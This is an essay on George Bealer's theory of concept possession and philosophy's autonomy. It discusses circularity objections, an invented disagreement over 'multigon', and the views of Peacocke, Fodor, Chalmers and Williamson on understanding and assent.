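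Bealer wanted his theory of concepts to support two claims. The first is that philosophy is autonomous. The second, which he called the *authority* of philosophy, is that when philosophy and science both try to answer the same central philosophical question, philosophy can in most cases provide stronger support in principle. Bealer (1996) thought that these claims had been dominant through most of intellectual history and had lost ground because people came to respect science too much.

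He called a question central if it does not concern particular people or events, would interest philosophers anywhere, and asks what something must be. Socrates, for example, wanted to know what piety is, not which of Euthyphro's acts happened to be pious. Philosophers often use scientific findings to answer such questions, but Bealer thought they could nearly always rely instead on the mere possibility of what was found. Experiments were needed to show that blindsight occurs, but its possibility is enough to show that sight can occur without awareness, and we can judge by intuition that it is possible.

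He argued for autonomy from the number of intuitions that full understanding makes possible, and for authority from their quality. He also pointed out that either conclusion would be hard to refute. Both concern only what is possible, so a critic would have to show that such knowledge is impossible, which would itself take philosophical argument.

Alexander Sarch, in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* (2010), attacked the inference from determinate possession to autonomy. He also thought the account of determinate possession had serious problems.

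One weak point in Bealer's inference is that it moves from the premise that thinkers could determinately possess most of the central concepts to a conclusion about most of the central questions that have answers. If the concept of causation were among the exceptions, thinkers might be unable to answer a great many questions about freedom, explanation and knowledge. Also, a question usually involves several concepts, so there would have to be a single possible thinker who fully understands them all, not just a different possible thinker for each. Bealer could reasonably say that nothing suggests that full understanding of one philosophical concept excludes full understanding of another. The objection about exceptions is harder to answer, because it depends on which concepts they are.

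Shaffer (2007), in *Bealer on the Autonomy of Philosophical and Scientific Knowledge*, criticizes the claim that philosophers seek necessary truths. He argues that much of philosophy consists of claims about how an ideal agent would think or act, and that these claims are only contingently true. His main example is the principle that if you justifiably believe one thing, and justifiably believe that it implies another, then you justifiably believe the other. Real people do not satisfy this principle, because their memory and powers of calculation are limited. Shaffer therefore reads it as a claim about what would be true of someone with unlimited memory and infinite powers of calculation. But this claim is not necessary, since such a being could exist for only a trillionth of a second, or be deceived by a demon, and never draw the conclusions. Bealer cannot dismiss the principle as belonging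 to science, because it contains only words that he counts as stable, such as "believe" and "justify".

Bealer could reject Shaffer's reading of the principle. Perhaps the principle means only that someone with the first two justified beliefs has good reason to accept the third, whether or not they ever do, and that could be a necessary truth. He could also say that pure thought can establish some contingent truths, in which case philosophy could be autonomous even if Shaffer is right.

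But Shaffer's examples also bear on Bealer's own claims about ideal thinkers, which are supposed to be necessary. The being that lasts a trillionth of a second doesn't threaten those claims, because they concern only thinkers who have gathered their intuitions and built a theory from them. The demon is a bigger problem, because it could tamper with the intuitions of a thinker at any level of intelligence, attention and memory, and the thinker's theory would then be mostly false. To keep the link between intuition and truth necessary, Bealer would have to add freedom from tampering to his open-ended list of cognitive conditions, or else give up his neutrality and argue that no such demon is possible.

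## Two speakers at odds over triangles and the circularity objection

The thinkers in Bealer's examples either work alone or belong to tribes whose members all agree. His theory is harder to apply when two people who seem equally competent disagree. The invented case below continues his story of the woman who used the word "multigon" in her private journal.

Irene and Jonas inherit the journal. It contains no definition, so they learn the word from the woman's entries and from talking to each other. They agree that rectangles, pentagons and chiliagons are multigons, and that circles and open zigzags are not. Then Irene calls a triangle a multigon, and Jonas says it isn't one. The journal never mentions triangles. Both are intelligent and careful, but after a week of thought it still seems to Irene that a triangle is a multigon and to Jonas that it cannot be.

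Both speakers include rectangles, so the two candidate properties differ slightly from Bealer's. The wide one is still the property of being a closed plane figure with straight sides, but the narrow one now also requires at least four sides. Jonas can give a reason for drawing the line there, because a triangle has no diagonals (lines joining two corners that are not neighbours) and figures with more sides do.

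### What could decide between them

Suppose that Irene and Jonas are considering the same proposition, that they both understand it determinately, and that neither verdict would change however much better they thought. By the correctness clause of Bealer's definition, both verdicts would then be true, which is impossible. So at least one of these suppositions is false, and there are three possible diagnoses:

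- *Two concepts.* Irene's word expresses the wide concept and Jonas's the narrow one. They each understand their own concept, and they are both right.
- *Misunderstanding.* They share one concept and one of them misunderstands it, as Burge's patient misunderstood the concept of arthritis.
- *Poor cognitive conditions.* They share a concept and both understand it, but one of them has not thought well enough, or lacks some further concept that would change their mind.

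If we knew that triangles were multigons in the sense the two speakers share, we would know that the mistake was Jonas's. We want to know whether we can choose a diagnosis without knowing this.

We can get some evidence about their cognitive conditions by testing their memory and attention on other subjects, letting them sleep, and teaching them more geometry. If Jonas then notices a mistake in his reasoning and changes his mind, as people do when they see why the village barber is impossible, he was probably just thinking badly. But if they both keep their verdicts, Jonas may still just be thinking badly, because Bealer's conditions can be far better than any we could arrange.

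We can also ask how Irene and Jonas would react to further evidence about the journal. Suppose they found a lost page on which the woman had written that triangles are the simplest multigons. If Jonas would say that he had been wrong, he was trying to use the word as she did and had misunderstood her concept, but if he would go on using the word in his own way, he has a different concept. We can ask him this without finding the page, so we can learn whether he defers to her without knowing what she thought about triangles.

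But perhaps they defer to nobody, and their past use fits both properties equally well. This resembles a puzzle about following rules that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If someone has used the word "plus" for only a limited number of sums, what makes it true that they mean addition, and not an operation that gives the same results for those sums but different results for later ones? Bealer thought his definition promised a solution. By completeness, anyone who understands the question "What is 1000 + 2?" and thinks well enough will have intuitions about it, and by correctness, those intuitions will give the right answer. This explains how a person who means addition can go on to new sums, but not what makes them mean addition. We would need that second kind of explanation for Jonas.

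### Three charges of circularity

A critic might conclude that the theory is circular because we cannot use it to determine who understands the word "multigon" until we know whether triangles are multigons. This objection contains three different charges, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

- *The definitional charge.* Bealer defines determinate understanding by how determinately understood propositions behave. This seems to use the notion he is trying to define.
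- *The explanatory charge.* He says that people's intuitions are reliable because they possess the concept determinately. If possessing it determinately just means having reliable intuitions, this explains nothing. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is a power to make people sleep.
- *The epistemic charge.* Jonas can check whether he possesses the concept only by consulting his intuitions about it, and whether to trust them is what he wanted to know.

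### Defining a mode by quantifying over modes

Bealer answered the definitional charge with a method that Bealer compared to functional definitions in the philosophy of mind. Suppose we say that pain is the state that injuries cause and that causes worry, and that worry is the state that pain causes and that keeps people awake. We have defined pain by worry and worry by pain. To get out of the circle, we replace both words with variables:

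*x* is in pain ↔ ∃P ∃W [ injuries cause P, P causes W, W keeps people awake, and *x* is in P ]

In words, there are two states such that injuries cause the first, the first causes the second, and the second keeps people awake. To be in pain is to be in the first state. The definition no longer uses the words "pain" or "worry". Philosophers call this method Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey.

Bealer's variable *m* serves the same purpose. He says that determinateness is the mode *m* such that people who understand a proposition in *m* have correct stable verdicts and meet the two completeness conditions. This description does not use the notion of understanding determinately. The variable ranges over all natural modes of understanding, including determinateness, but this is harmless. We can identify someone as the tallest person in a room even though they are one of the people in it.

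The definition uses other psychological notions, such as intuition, belief and intelligence. Bealer thought any successful account of understanding would need them. He didn't consider this circular, because he wanted to clarify what it is to possess a concept, not to reduce it to something nonpsychological. People can also have intuitions and beliefs while misunderstanding the concepts involved, so using these notions doesn't presuppose determinate possession.

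The method works only if some modes of understanding are excluded. For example, we could define a mode as understanding propositions about arthritis the way Burge's patient does, but only those on which his stable verdicts would be right. This mode has the correctness property by construction. If it were allowed, the patient would possess the concept of arthritis determinately whenever he considered whether he had arthritis in his wrists.

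Bealer excluded such inventions by distinguishing *natural* relations from *Cambridge* ones. When a daughter outgrows her father, he becomes shorter than her although nothing has happened to him, which philosophers call a mere Cambridge change. Similarly, the patient doesn't change his way of understanding "arthritis" when he stops thinking about his wrists and starts thinking about his thigh. He has the same misunderstanding throughout, and the artificial mode is only a part selected from it.

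This distinction is plausible, and Bealer defended it at length in his 1982 book *Quality and Concept*. But it has to be independent of truth. If we called a way of understanding "natural" only after seeing that it led to the right answers, the account would be circular again.

A definition of this form can also fail to pick anything out. "The largest prime number" is not circular, but there is no such number. So Bealer's method answers the charge that his definition is circular, but it doesn't show that there is a natural mode with the properties he lists.

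### Conditions that amount to "whatever it takes"

A definition can avoid circularity and still be empty. The British philosopher Crispin Wright raised this problem for claims of the following form, which link what people judge under suitable conditions C to what is true:

C(*x*) → ( *x* judges that *a* is F ↔ *a* is F )

Wright thought we could state the conditions for colour. The person must see the object in plain view, be attentive, and have no doubts about how well they can see. If such a person judges a tomato to be red exactly when it is red, we have learned something about redness. But if the conditions are just "whatever it takes to get the answer right", the claim is true of any subject, including the number of fish in the sea, and we learn nothing about the subject from it. Wright therefore required the conditions to be substantial.

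Bealer's conditions are open to this suspicion because he leaves the list of them open-ended and sets no limit on how good they may be. He described a process of gathering intuitions and building theories, but he called it a heuristic and didn't strictly require it. The neutral course, he said, was to quantify over all the processes a person might go through to settle a question using intuitions as evidence. He wrote that the person "will eventually do the right thing" at some level of cognitive conditions and with some stock of concepts.

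The definition is still not trivial, for three reasons. First, the only evidence is intuition, and unlimited intelligence would not let anyone intuit how many fish there are. Second, a stable verdict must survive *every* further improvement, so being right at some level isn't enough. Third, the thinker's mode of understanding must stay the same, so Burge's patient would keep his false verdict about thighs, whereas under "whatever it takes" conditions he would get it right.

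The risk is that we could use the definition to dismiss any verdict from Jonas that would count against the link between understanding and truth. If he gives the wrong verdict, we can say that his conditions are not yet good enough. If he gives it at every level, we can say that he misunderstands the concept. If it never seems to him either way, we can say that he doesn't fully understand it, as Bealer himself recommended for people whose intuitions never settle a question. It is acceptable for a definition to rule out counterexamples, since no unmarried man could refute the definition of a bachelor. But if we dismiss every potential counterexample, we cannot cite the lack of counterexamples as support for the link.

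### Peacocke's conditions, one concept at a time

Christopher Peacocke avoided a general definition of full understanding. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he proposed to state separately, for each concept, what a thinker must do to possess it. His accounts have the form:

Concept F is the unique concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet condition A(C)

His simplest example is conjunction, the concept that the word "and" expresses. It is the concept C such that a thinker who possesses it finds three kinds of inference "primitively compelling", and finds them so because of their form:

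- from *p* C *q* to *p*
- from *p* C *q* to *q*
- from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p* C *q*

*Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), a review of the book, explains what "primitively" means. The thinker finds the inference compelling, but not because they derived it from something else, and they can possess the concept without treating the inference's correctness as depending on anything further.

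Peacocke also used a variable where the concept would otherwise appear. To avoid circularity, he added that we must not use the concept when we describe what the thinker believes. In an account of the concept of red, for example, we may say that the thinker responds in certain ways to things that look red, but not that the thinker believes they are red, since only someone who has the concept can believe that.

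He then needed to explain why the inferences are correct. In his view, the concept refers to whatever makes them correct. Conjunction therefore refers to the function that gives a true result only when both parts are true, because no other function makes all three kinds of inference correct. On this account, people's core judgments about a concept are right because the concept refers to whatever makes them right, which is quite different from Bealer's explanation of reliability.

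We might write two conditions for "multigon". Someone with the wide concept finds it primitively compelling that a closed plane figure with straight sides is a multigon, whatever the number of sides, while someone with the narrow concept finds this compelling only for figures with at least four sides. If these are the correct conditions, Irene satisfies the first and Jonas the second, so they have different concepts. A misunderstanding would be possible only if Jonas was using the word in deference to somebody else. Peacocke allows this, because he accepts Burge's view that people can have thoughts containing a concept they do not possess.

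Ludwig doubted that the method would work for many concepts. Peacocke has to assume that only one assignment of references would make the thinker rational, which Ludwig found implausible. With "multigon", for example, the wide and the narrow property both made everything Irene and Jonas had said correct before anyone mentioned triangles.

Ludwig also noted that accepting Burge's view undermines the reason for Peacocke's rule. If the patient can believe things about arthritis without possessing the concept, then we can mention a concept in describing a thinker's beliefs without presupposing that the thinker possesses it. This weakens Peacocke's account but helps Bealer's. Bealer describes what his thinkers intuit *about multigons*, which Peacocke's rule forbids, but this is harmless because they need only the weak, nominal kind of possession to have such intuitions.

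### Fodor's objection to sorting and inference

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor argued that accounts like Peacocke's cannot avoid the circularity. He was arguing against the view that having a concept consists in abilities to sort things or draw inferences.

Someone might separate dogs from other animals by whether they bark, and so have the concept of a barker but not of a dog. We could test this by asking how they would sort a dog that couldn't bark. But this doesn't help when two concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. Anyone who sorts triangles from other figures also sorts trilaterals from other figures. Jonas might sort by counting sides or by looking for diagonals, and he would sort every possible figure the same way. The difference would lie in which concept he sorts *by*, and he can sort by a concept only if he already has it.

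Fodor's example for inference is Peacocke's account of conjunction. He imagines a disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept a sentence of the form "*p* and *q*" whenever they accept both parts, and only then. They make the right transitions, but only as a symptom, so they may not understand "and". The inferences must therefore compel the thinker for the right reason, which Peacocke says is their form. Fodor replies that their logical form includes "and", so a thinker who recognizes it already has the concept of conjunction. Their grammatical form can't be the right reason, because it doesn't make them valid.

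Peacocke could answer that victims of the disease do not find the inferences compelling, because they draw them by reflex and not for a reason. He would then have to say what it is to find something compelling. Ludwig pointed out that Peacocke's definition explains "primitively" but not "compelling".

Fodor had an older objection that applies to Irene and Jonas, who draw different conclusions from the fact that a figure is a triangle. If every inference a person draws with a concept is part of having it, Irene and Jonas have never shared a concept, and neither have any other two people who differ about anything. But if only some inferences count, we need a principled way to say which. Fodor thought this would require a distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, and that nobody had managed to draw one. Bealer claimed that he didn't have to say which inferences count because he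 quantified over modes.

Another objection concerns favourable conditions. Fodor imagines a bluebird that flies at night. Blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person who can recognize each in the right conditions may not know how to recognize a blue night-flier. Yet anyone who has the two simpler concepts can form the complex one. Bealer is less vulnerable to this objection because his conditions, such as intelligence and attention, are qualities of the thinker and do not change from one concept to another.

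Fodor held that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs, which is close to Bealer's nominal possession. On either view, Irene and Jonas both have whatever concepts their thoughts contain, whoever is right about triangles. Fodor added nothing about how *well* a person understands a concept, which was Bealer's main question. Bealer therefore avoids Fodor's circularity objection, because he does not try to explain how people come to have thoughts about multigons.

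Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, traces the difference between Fodor and Peacocke to what each wanted a theory of concepts to do. Fodor wanted to explain how the mind works, while Peacocke was largely concerned with what justifies our beliefs. Fodor thought we might eventually have to choose between a theory that serves one purpose and one that serves the other. Bealer's purpose is closer to Peacocke's, which makes the explanatory charge serious for him, because he wants understanding to explain why intuitions are evidence.

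### The ground of reliability

Bealer answers the explanatory charge by saying that determinate possession is the ground of reliable intuitions, not the reliability itself, and that a ground can explain what depends on it. In the same way, we can explain why opium makes people sleep by saying that it contains morphine, which acts on particular receptors in the brain, whereas saying that it has the power to make people sleep explains nothing.

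The claim that opium makes people sleep because of something in its chemical make-up, whatever that is, lies between these. It leaves out most of the detail, but it could be false, since the patients might be responding to the doctor's soothing voice. Bealer's explanation is of this intermediate kind. It implies that reliable intuitions come from the way a person understands a proposition, not from luck or from superior beings who control the person's guesses, as in the case of the telepathic guesser.

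Such explanations can be valuable. Gregor Mendel explained the proportions of tall and short pea plants by hereditary factors that he could describe only through their effects. But his theory also predicted the proportions in new crosses, which he could count. Bealer's theory predicts that a person who comes to understand a concept fully will have more and better intuitions about it, but our main evidence that they understand it fully is that they have such intuitions.

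The structure of a glass also makes it fragile only because of the laws of nature, whereas Bealer needs the link between understanding and true intuitions to hold whatever the laws are. His definition ensures this by admitting only modes for which the link is necessary, but there might be no such modes. We could likewise define a drug as "the substance that could not possibly fail to cause sleep", and the definition would be clear even if no such substance existed.

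Bealer's evidence for such a mode comes from his examples, such as the woman with the journal. He also thought that the only rival explanation was a kind of nonsensory perception of concepts, as in Gödel's account of mathematics, and that his own was simpler. He hoped his explanation would answer Paul Benacerraf's question of how mathematicians can have reliable beliefs about numbers, which don't cause anything. On Bealer's view, numbers don't need to affect mathematicians, because understanding mathematical concepts involves the potential for true intuitions.

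This only partly answers the explanatory charge. If there is a ground, saying that intuitions are reliable because of it is not empty, but Bealer describes the ground only by what it makes possible. Readers who accept his offer to do without such grounds lose this answer, because for them possession is just the possibility of true intuitions and so cannot explain that possibility.

### Checking one's own understanding

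Neither quantifying over modes nor appealing to a ground answers the epistemic charge, because neither gives Jonas a way to find out which mode he is in. Yet Bealer wanted his definition to help with this. He knew of two ways to weaken completeness to allow for cases like water and H₂O, and he presented the one that made the test propositions easy to identify, so that people would know how to establish their own understanding.

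Jonas can therefore ask himself whether being a multigon is the same property as being a closed plane figure with straight sides, being such a figure with at least four sides, or having a diagonal. Suppose he goes through Bealer's process and reaches a settled answer, and Irene does the same and reaches the opposite answer.

The procedure is better at revealing gaps than errors. If Jonas had no intuition about triangles however long he thought, he would know that something was missing. If his intuitions conflicted, as they did for Bealer's student who thought that −3 was prime, he could correct himself. But a misunderstanding that is consistent and raises no doubts feels just like understanding, as it did for Burge's patient, who needed a doctor to correct him.

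Bealer's argument that refusing to trust intuitions defeats itself is a fair reply to a sceptic who doubts all intuitions at once, but Jonas has a different problem. Irene is just as careful as he is, her intuition contradicts his, and she has the same general reason to trust her intuitions as he has to trust his. Two people with good eyesight who disagree about what is in a distant field can walk over and look, but Jonas and Irene have no similar way to check unless they find the missing page.

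### A test for verbal disputes

They may not need one. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers discusses William James's famous question of whether a man who walks around a tree goes round a squirrel that moves around the trunk, always keeping it between them. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it. Once we distinguish these meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

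Chalmers proposes testing such disputes by the method of elimination. We forbid the suspect word and ask whether the parties can still find a disagreement whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is substantive. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else that matters to them.

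For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends giving the word a different subscript for each proposed answer. Let "multigon₁" mean a closed plane figure with straight sides, and let "multigon₂" mean such a figure with at least four sides. Irene and Jonas agree that a triangle is a multigon₁ but not a multigon₂, that only multigons₂ have diagonals, and that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. They have only the word left to disagree about, so by Chalmers's test their dispute is verbal.

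We can't tell from this which of the three diagnoses is correct. In a *narrowly* verbal dispute, the two parties mean different things by the same sentence, as Irene and Jonas would if they had different concepts. But Chalmers also counts *broadly* verbal disputes, which arise from a disagreement about what a word means. Suppose the people arguing about the squirrel both intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in their community, where it has a single meaning. They then mean the same thing and one of them is wrong, but the dispute is just as pointless. Irene and Jonas would be in this position if one of them misunderstood a concept they shared. Even poor reflection can produce a broadly verbal dispute, as when someone briefly thinks that every false statement is a lie.

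The test can therefore show that nothing in geometry depends on the dispute, without showing who understands the word. It is also slightly circular, because a person has to judge whether the dispute that remains is itself verbal. Chalmers accepts this, and offers the test as a way of using clear cases to judge unclear ones, not as a definition. The test also assumes that Irene and Jonas mean the same by "side" and "straight". If they doubted this, they could repeat the test on those words, but they would need other words to state their doubts.

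Speakers may eventually run out of words for describing their disagreement, which Chalmers calls *vocabulary exhaustion*. If a language's only moral word were "good", two speakers might disagree about whether an action was good and be unable to say anything more about their disagreement without using that word. It would not follow that their dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, and that in a language as rich as English they arise only for words that express especially primitive concepts.

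Philosophers who disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism can often continue their discussion without the term "free will". If they still disagree about whether people would be morally responsible for what they do if determinism were true, their dispute is substantive, but they may agree about that too. Chalmers believes that "What is X?" questions, such as "What is knowledge?", are especially likely to lead to disputes that are at least partly verbal. Bealer thought philosophers could in principle answer these questions by intuition. Two people who disagree about whether the traveller who passes the disguised poodles knows that there is a sheep in the pasture might agree that the belief is true, reasonable and lucky. If that is all they care about, they can stop arguing and use two different words. If one of them still thinks that the traveller lacks something important,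 they have a real disagreement, and they can't use Bealer's definition to work out which of them understands the concept of knowledge.

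## Competent speakers who deny that every vixen is a vixen

"Multigon" is an invented word with only two users, so it is not surprising that nobody can tell which of them understands it. Ordinary words seem different. Most people would conclude that someone who seriously denies that vixens are female foxes does not know what "vixen" means. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, recalls an example from H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson. If a neighbour tells us that her three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, we will not believe her, but we would change our minds if the child came in and explained the theory. If she tells us that her three-year-old is an adult, and is not speaking figuratively, we will conclude that she does not know what one of her words means.

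Timothy Williamson rejected this conclusion in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). The neighbour might have a conspiracy theory that explains away the evidence, or believe that polluted water slows people's development. She would be foolish, but she could still know what "adult" means. His main examples concern a sentence that looks even harder to deny, "Every vixen is a vixen". It is a truth of logic, which a person can see is true without knowing what a vixen is.

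### Peter and Stephen

Peter speaks English as well as anyone, but he has an unusual view about the word "every" and has spent too much time on the internet. He reasons as follows:

1. "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F.
2. So "Every vixen is a vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen.
3. There are no foxes (he believes a conspiracy theory to this effect), and so there are no vixens.
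4. So it is not true that every vixen is a vixen.

The reasoning is valid, so any mistake must be in the premises. According to modern logic, "Every F is a G" means only that nothing is an F without being a G, which is automatically true if there are no Fs. Peter thinks it also means that there are some Fs. With V(*x*) for "*x* is a vixen", the two readings are:

- Standard: ∀*x* ( V(*x*) → V(*x*) )
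- Peter's: ∀*x* ( V(*x*) → V(*x*) ) ∧ ∃*x* V(*x*)

Peter accepts what the two readings share and rejects what his own reading adds, that there are vixens. He denies the sentence only because he holds both of his odd beliefs. If he believed in foxes, he would accept the sentence on his own reading, and if he accepted the standard reading, he would think the sentence was true even without foxes. His view about "every" has some basis, since traditional logic allowed people to infer "Some S is P" from "Every S is P", and it would be strange for a childless man to say that all his children are asleep.

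Stephen's reason is that words such as "vixen" are vague. Foxes evolved gradually from animals that were not foxes, so some of their female ancestors were borderline cases. Stephen thinks it is neither true nor false that such an animal was a vixen. He concludes that some instances of "Every vixen is a vixen" are neither true nor false, and that the whole sentence is neither true nor false as well.

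The rules of the logician S. C. Kleene show how someone could get this result. They give a sentence the value 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if it is neither. The value of "if A then B" is B's value or 1 minus A's value, whichever is larger. A sentence about everything has the lowest value found among its instances.

| Animal | "It is a vixen" | "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen" |
|---|---|---|
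| A vixen in the garden | 1 | 1 |
| A dog | 0 | 1 |
| A borderline ancestor | ½ | ½ |

The lowest value in the last column is ½, so "Every vixen is a vixen" is neither true nor false. Stephen will not assent to the sentence, though he doesn't think it is false.

Williamson imagines that both men are philosophers who have published articles defending their views about the logic of "every". They insist that they are using the word with its ordinary English meaning. Williamson thinks they are like most philosophers, perfectly competent in their own language but "a bit odd in some of their views".

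### The principle under attack

Philosophers who want to explain how people can know things just by thinking have often appealed to a link between understanding a sentence and assenting to it. If nobody could understand "Every vixen is a vixen" without accepting it, we would not need a mysterious faculty to explain how people know it. We could also ignore anyone who denied it, because they would not understand what they were denying. Williamson considered several versions of the link:

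- *Assent.* Necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence assents to it.
- *Disposition.* Necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence is disposed to assent to it.
- *Knowledge.* Necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence knows that it is true.
- *Justification.* Necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence is justified in believing it.
- *Basis.* Whoever knows the sentence in the normal way knows it solely on the basis of understanding it.

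He argued that no sentence makes any of these principles true, and that the corresponding principles about grasping a thought fail too. If Peter and Stephen understand "Every vixen is a vixen", they are counterexamples to the assent version. The knowledge version would then fail too, because nobody knows something they do not accept.

Another problem is that people can know only what is true. The University of Notre Dame's *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a course handout on Williamson's argument, illustrates this with the Liar paradox. Suppose somebody introduced the word "true" by stipulating that every instance of the naive truth principle holds. The instances would seem to be the sort of sentence that people can know through understanding, but together they lead to a contradiction. Wikforss mentions Matti Eklund's proposal that competent users of words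 like "true" must be disposed to accept certain false sentences. If Eklund is right, understanding could be linked to assent without being linked to truth, and Bealer needs the link to truth.

### A logician who rejects modus ponens

Peter and Stephen are fictional, but Williamson also had a real example. *Modus ponens* is the rule that lets us infer "B" from "If A then B" and "A". Paul Boghossian had argued that understanding "if" requires assenting to inferences of this form. Yet in 1985 the distinguished logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to the rule.

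One of them concerns the American presidential election of 1980. Just before it, the polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe this, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

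Small doubts about the premises do not add up to the large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that Reagan has a 90 per cent chance of winning, Carter 9 per cent and Anderson 1 per cent. The first premise is certain and the second is 91 per cent likely, so together they are 91 per cent likely. But if Reagan loses, Anderson has only a 1 in 10 chance of winning.

Most philosophers think that modus ponens is valid and that something else has gone wrong in McGee's example. Williamson assumed that they are right, but his argument does not depend on it. If McGee is right, people who understand "if" can rightly reject an instance of modus ponens. If he is wrong, an expert on "if" who uses the word as fluently as anyone has rejected one by mistake. Someone who thinks that understanding "if" requires accepting modus ponens could limit the claim to simple cases, in which the consequent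 is not itself an "if" sentence, but Williamson could then invent a philosopher whose strange theory leads them to reject those too.

### Do they fully understand the sentence?

The simplest reply is that Peter and Stephen do not fully understand "Every vixen is a vixen". As the University of Notre Dame handout points out, the only word they could plausibly misunderstand is "every".

Williamson answered that having a wrong theory about a word is different from using it with another meaning. Two linguists with rival theories of "every" are usually both talking about the English word, and if the one with the wrong theory meant something else by it, they would not be disagreeing. Peter also nearly always uses the word as other people do. If he learns that every guest brought wine and that Ann was a guest, he concludes that Ann brought wine. Williamson drew on Quine's view that we should assess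 a person's beliefs as a whole, so that orthodox use in many places can make up for an unorthodox opinion in one.

Unlike Burge's patient, Peter and Stephen are experts and have nobody to defer to. Williamson held that people like them can misapply a word because of a theoretical error and still understand it fully. He added that even if they were not experts, he would see no reason to say that they understand it incompletely.

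Williamson describes Peter and his opponents as meaning the same thing by "every". One objection is that their dispute is merely verbal, since Peter agrees that nothing is a vixen without being a vixen. But in what Chalmers calls a broadly verbal dispute, both sides can mean the same thing by the word they disagree about.

His evidence is our judgment that the two men understand "every", which is itself a judgment about whether a concept, understanding, applies to an imaginary case. Someone convinced of the link between understanding and assent could reject that judgment. Still, most people would probably find it more convincing than the link, especially in McGee's case.

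Wikforss shares Williamson's judgment about the cases and agrees that no single sentence is a test of understanding. But she thinks he goes too far when he cuts every tie between understanding and belief. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the ordinary truths that people accept about vixens. There is a difference between these two claims:

- For some sentence among S₁ to Sₙ, necessarily, whoever understands "vixen" accepts that sentence.
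- Necessarily, whoever understands "vixen" accepts enough of S₁ to Sₙ.

Peter's case is evidence against claims of the first kind, but not against claims of the second kind. Claims of the second kind also explain why we would stop believing that someone understood "vixen" if they said that vixens are a kind of cheese, that people wear them on their feet and that the one in the garden is a prime number. But they explain much less about knowledge, because if understanding "vixen" does not require accepting any particular sentence, it does not guarantee knowing any particular one.

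Williamson proposed instead that a person understands a word by taking part in the social practice of using it. They fail to understand it when they have too little causal contact with that practice, or contact too superficial for them to join in fluently. Wikforss objects that such contact is not necessary for understanding, and is sufficient only if it already involves mutual understanding. The account is even less helpful for concepts because, as Williamson accepted, people can share a concept without ever having had contact with each other. The woman with the word "multigon" in Bealer's example has no social practice to take part in, so if she can understand her word, her understanding must consist in something else.

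### Dispositions that a theory hides

A wine glass packed in foam is fragile even though it would not break if someone dropped the box. Perhaps Peter is likewise disposed to assent to "Every vixen is a vixen", but his theory keeps him from doing so.

Williamson distinguished two versions of this reply. In one, the disposition belongs to Peter as a person, so he would assent under suitable conditions. But we can imagine that nobody could change Peter's mind. We know that the glass is fragile because we can take it out of the foam, or break another one like it, but Wikforss thinks there is no evidence that Peter has any such hidden disposition. Saying that he must have one just repeats the principle under dispute.

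In the other version, the disposition belongs to a part of Peter's mind that he is not aware of. For example, his brain might automatically mark sentences of the form "Every F is an F" as true before his conscious beliefs overrule it. Psychologists could test whether Peter slips and agrees with the sentence when he is tired, or takes longer to reject it than an ordinary falsehood. But Williamson thought that this reply relies on doubtful assumptions about how people reason. Even if the assumptions are true, they are true only of creatures with brains like ours, and the principle is supposed to hold necessarily. A slip also would not show that the disposition came from understanding, since it might be a habit left over from before Peter had his theory.

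### Justification without assent

Understanding a sentence might give a person a good reason to accept it, even if they don't accept it. On this view, Peter has a justification for believing that every vixen is a vixen but ignores it. This fits the common account on which a priori justification is based solely on understanding a proposition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that evidence from elsewhere can defeat such a justification. It gives the example of people whose only senses are touch and a bat-like sonar. If a person's sonar indicates that nothing is nearby, they have a reason to believe this that does not depend on touch, even though they may give up the belief when they put out a hand and feel a wall. Similarly, Peter's justification could come from understanding alone even if he later learned something that defeated it.

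This proposal needs a qualification, because some variants of Peter would not be justified in believing the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Suppose a boy's teachers, who have always been reliable, tell him that foxes are mythical and that "every" implies existence. He understands the sentence, but given what he has heard, he should not believe it. So understanding can guarantee at most some justification, which other evidence may outweigh.

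Williamson's answer concerns where the justification comes from. Suppose an ordinary person knows that every vixen is a vixen, and we say that they know it solely on the basis of their understanding. He asked what "their understanding" refers to, and found a problem with either answer:

- *It refers to the bare state of understanding the sentence.* Peter is in that state too, and he does not know that every vixen is a vixen, so the state is not enough for knowledge.
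- *It refers to whatever makes up this particular person's understanding.* This would presumably include their logical views and abilities. But a person can know any true sentence if they understand it and also have the abilities they need to evaluate it. In this sense, knowing that there are five apples in the bag is based on understanding too, together with the ability to see and count.

The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. If two people see a clock equally clearly, and one refuses to believe it because he thinks someone has tampered with it, the other still knows the time by looking. Her knowledge is based on sight even though he also sees the clock and doesn't know the time. Similarly, people who know that every vixen is a vixen could know it through an understanding that they share with Peter. Williamson could reply that they have better logical judgment than Peter,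 and that this judgment should get part of the credit for their knowledge.

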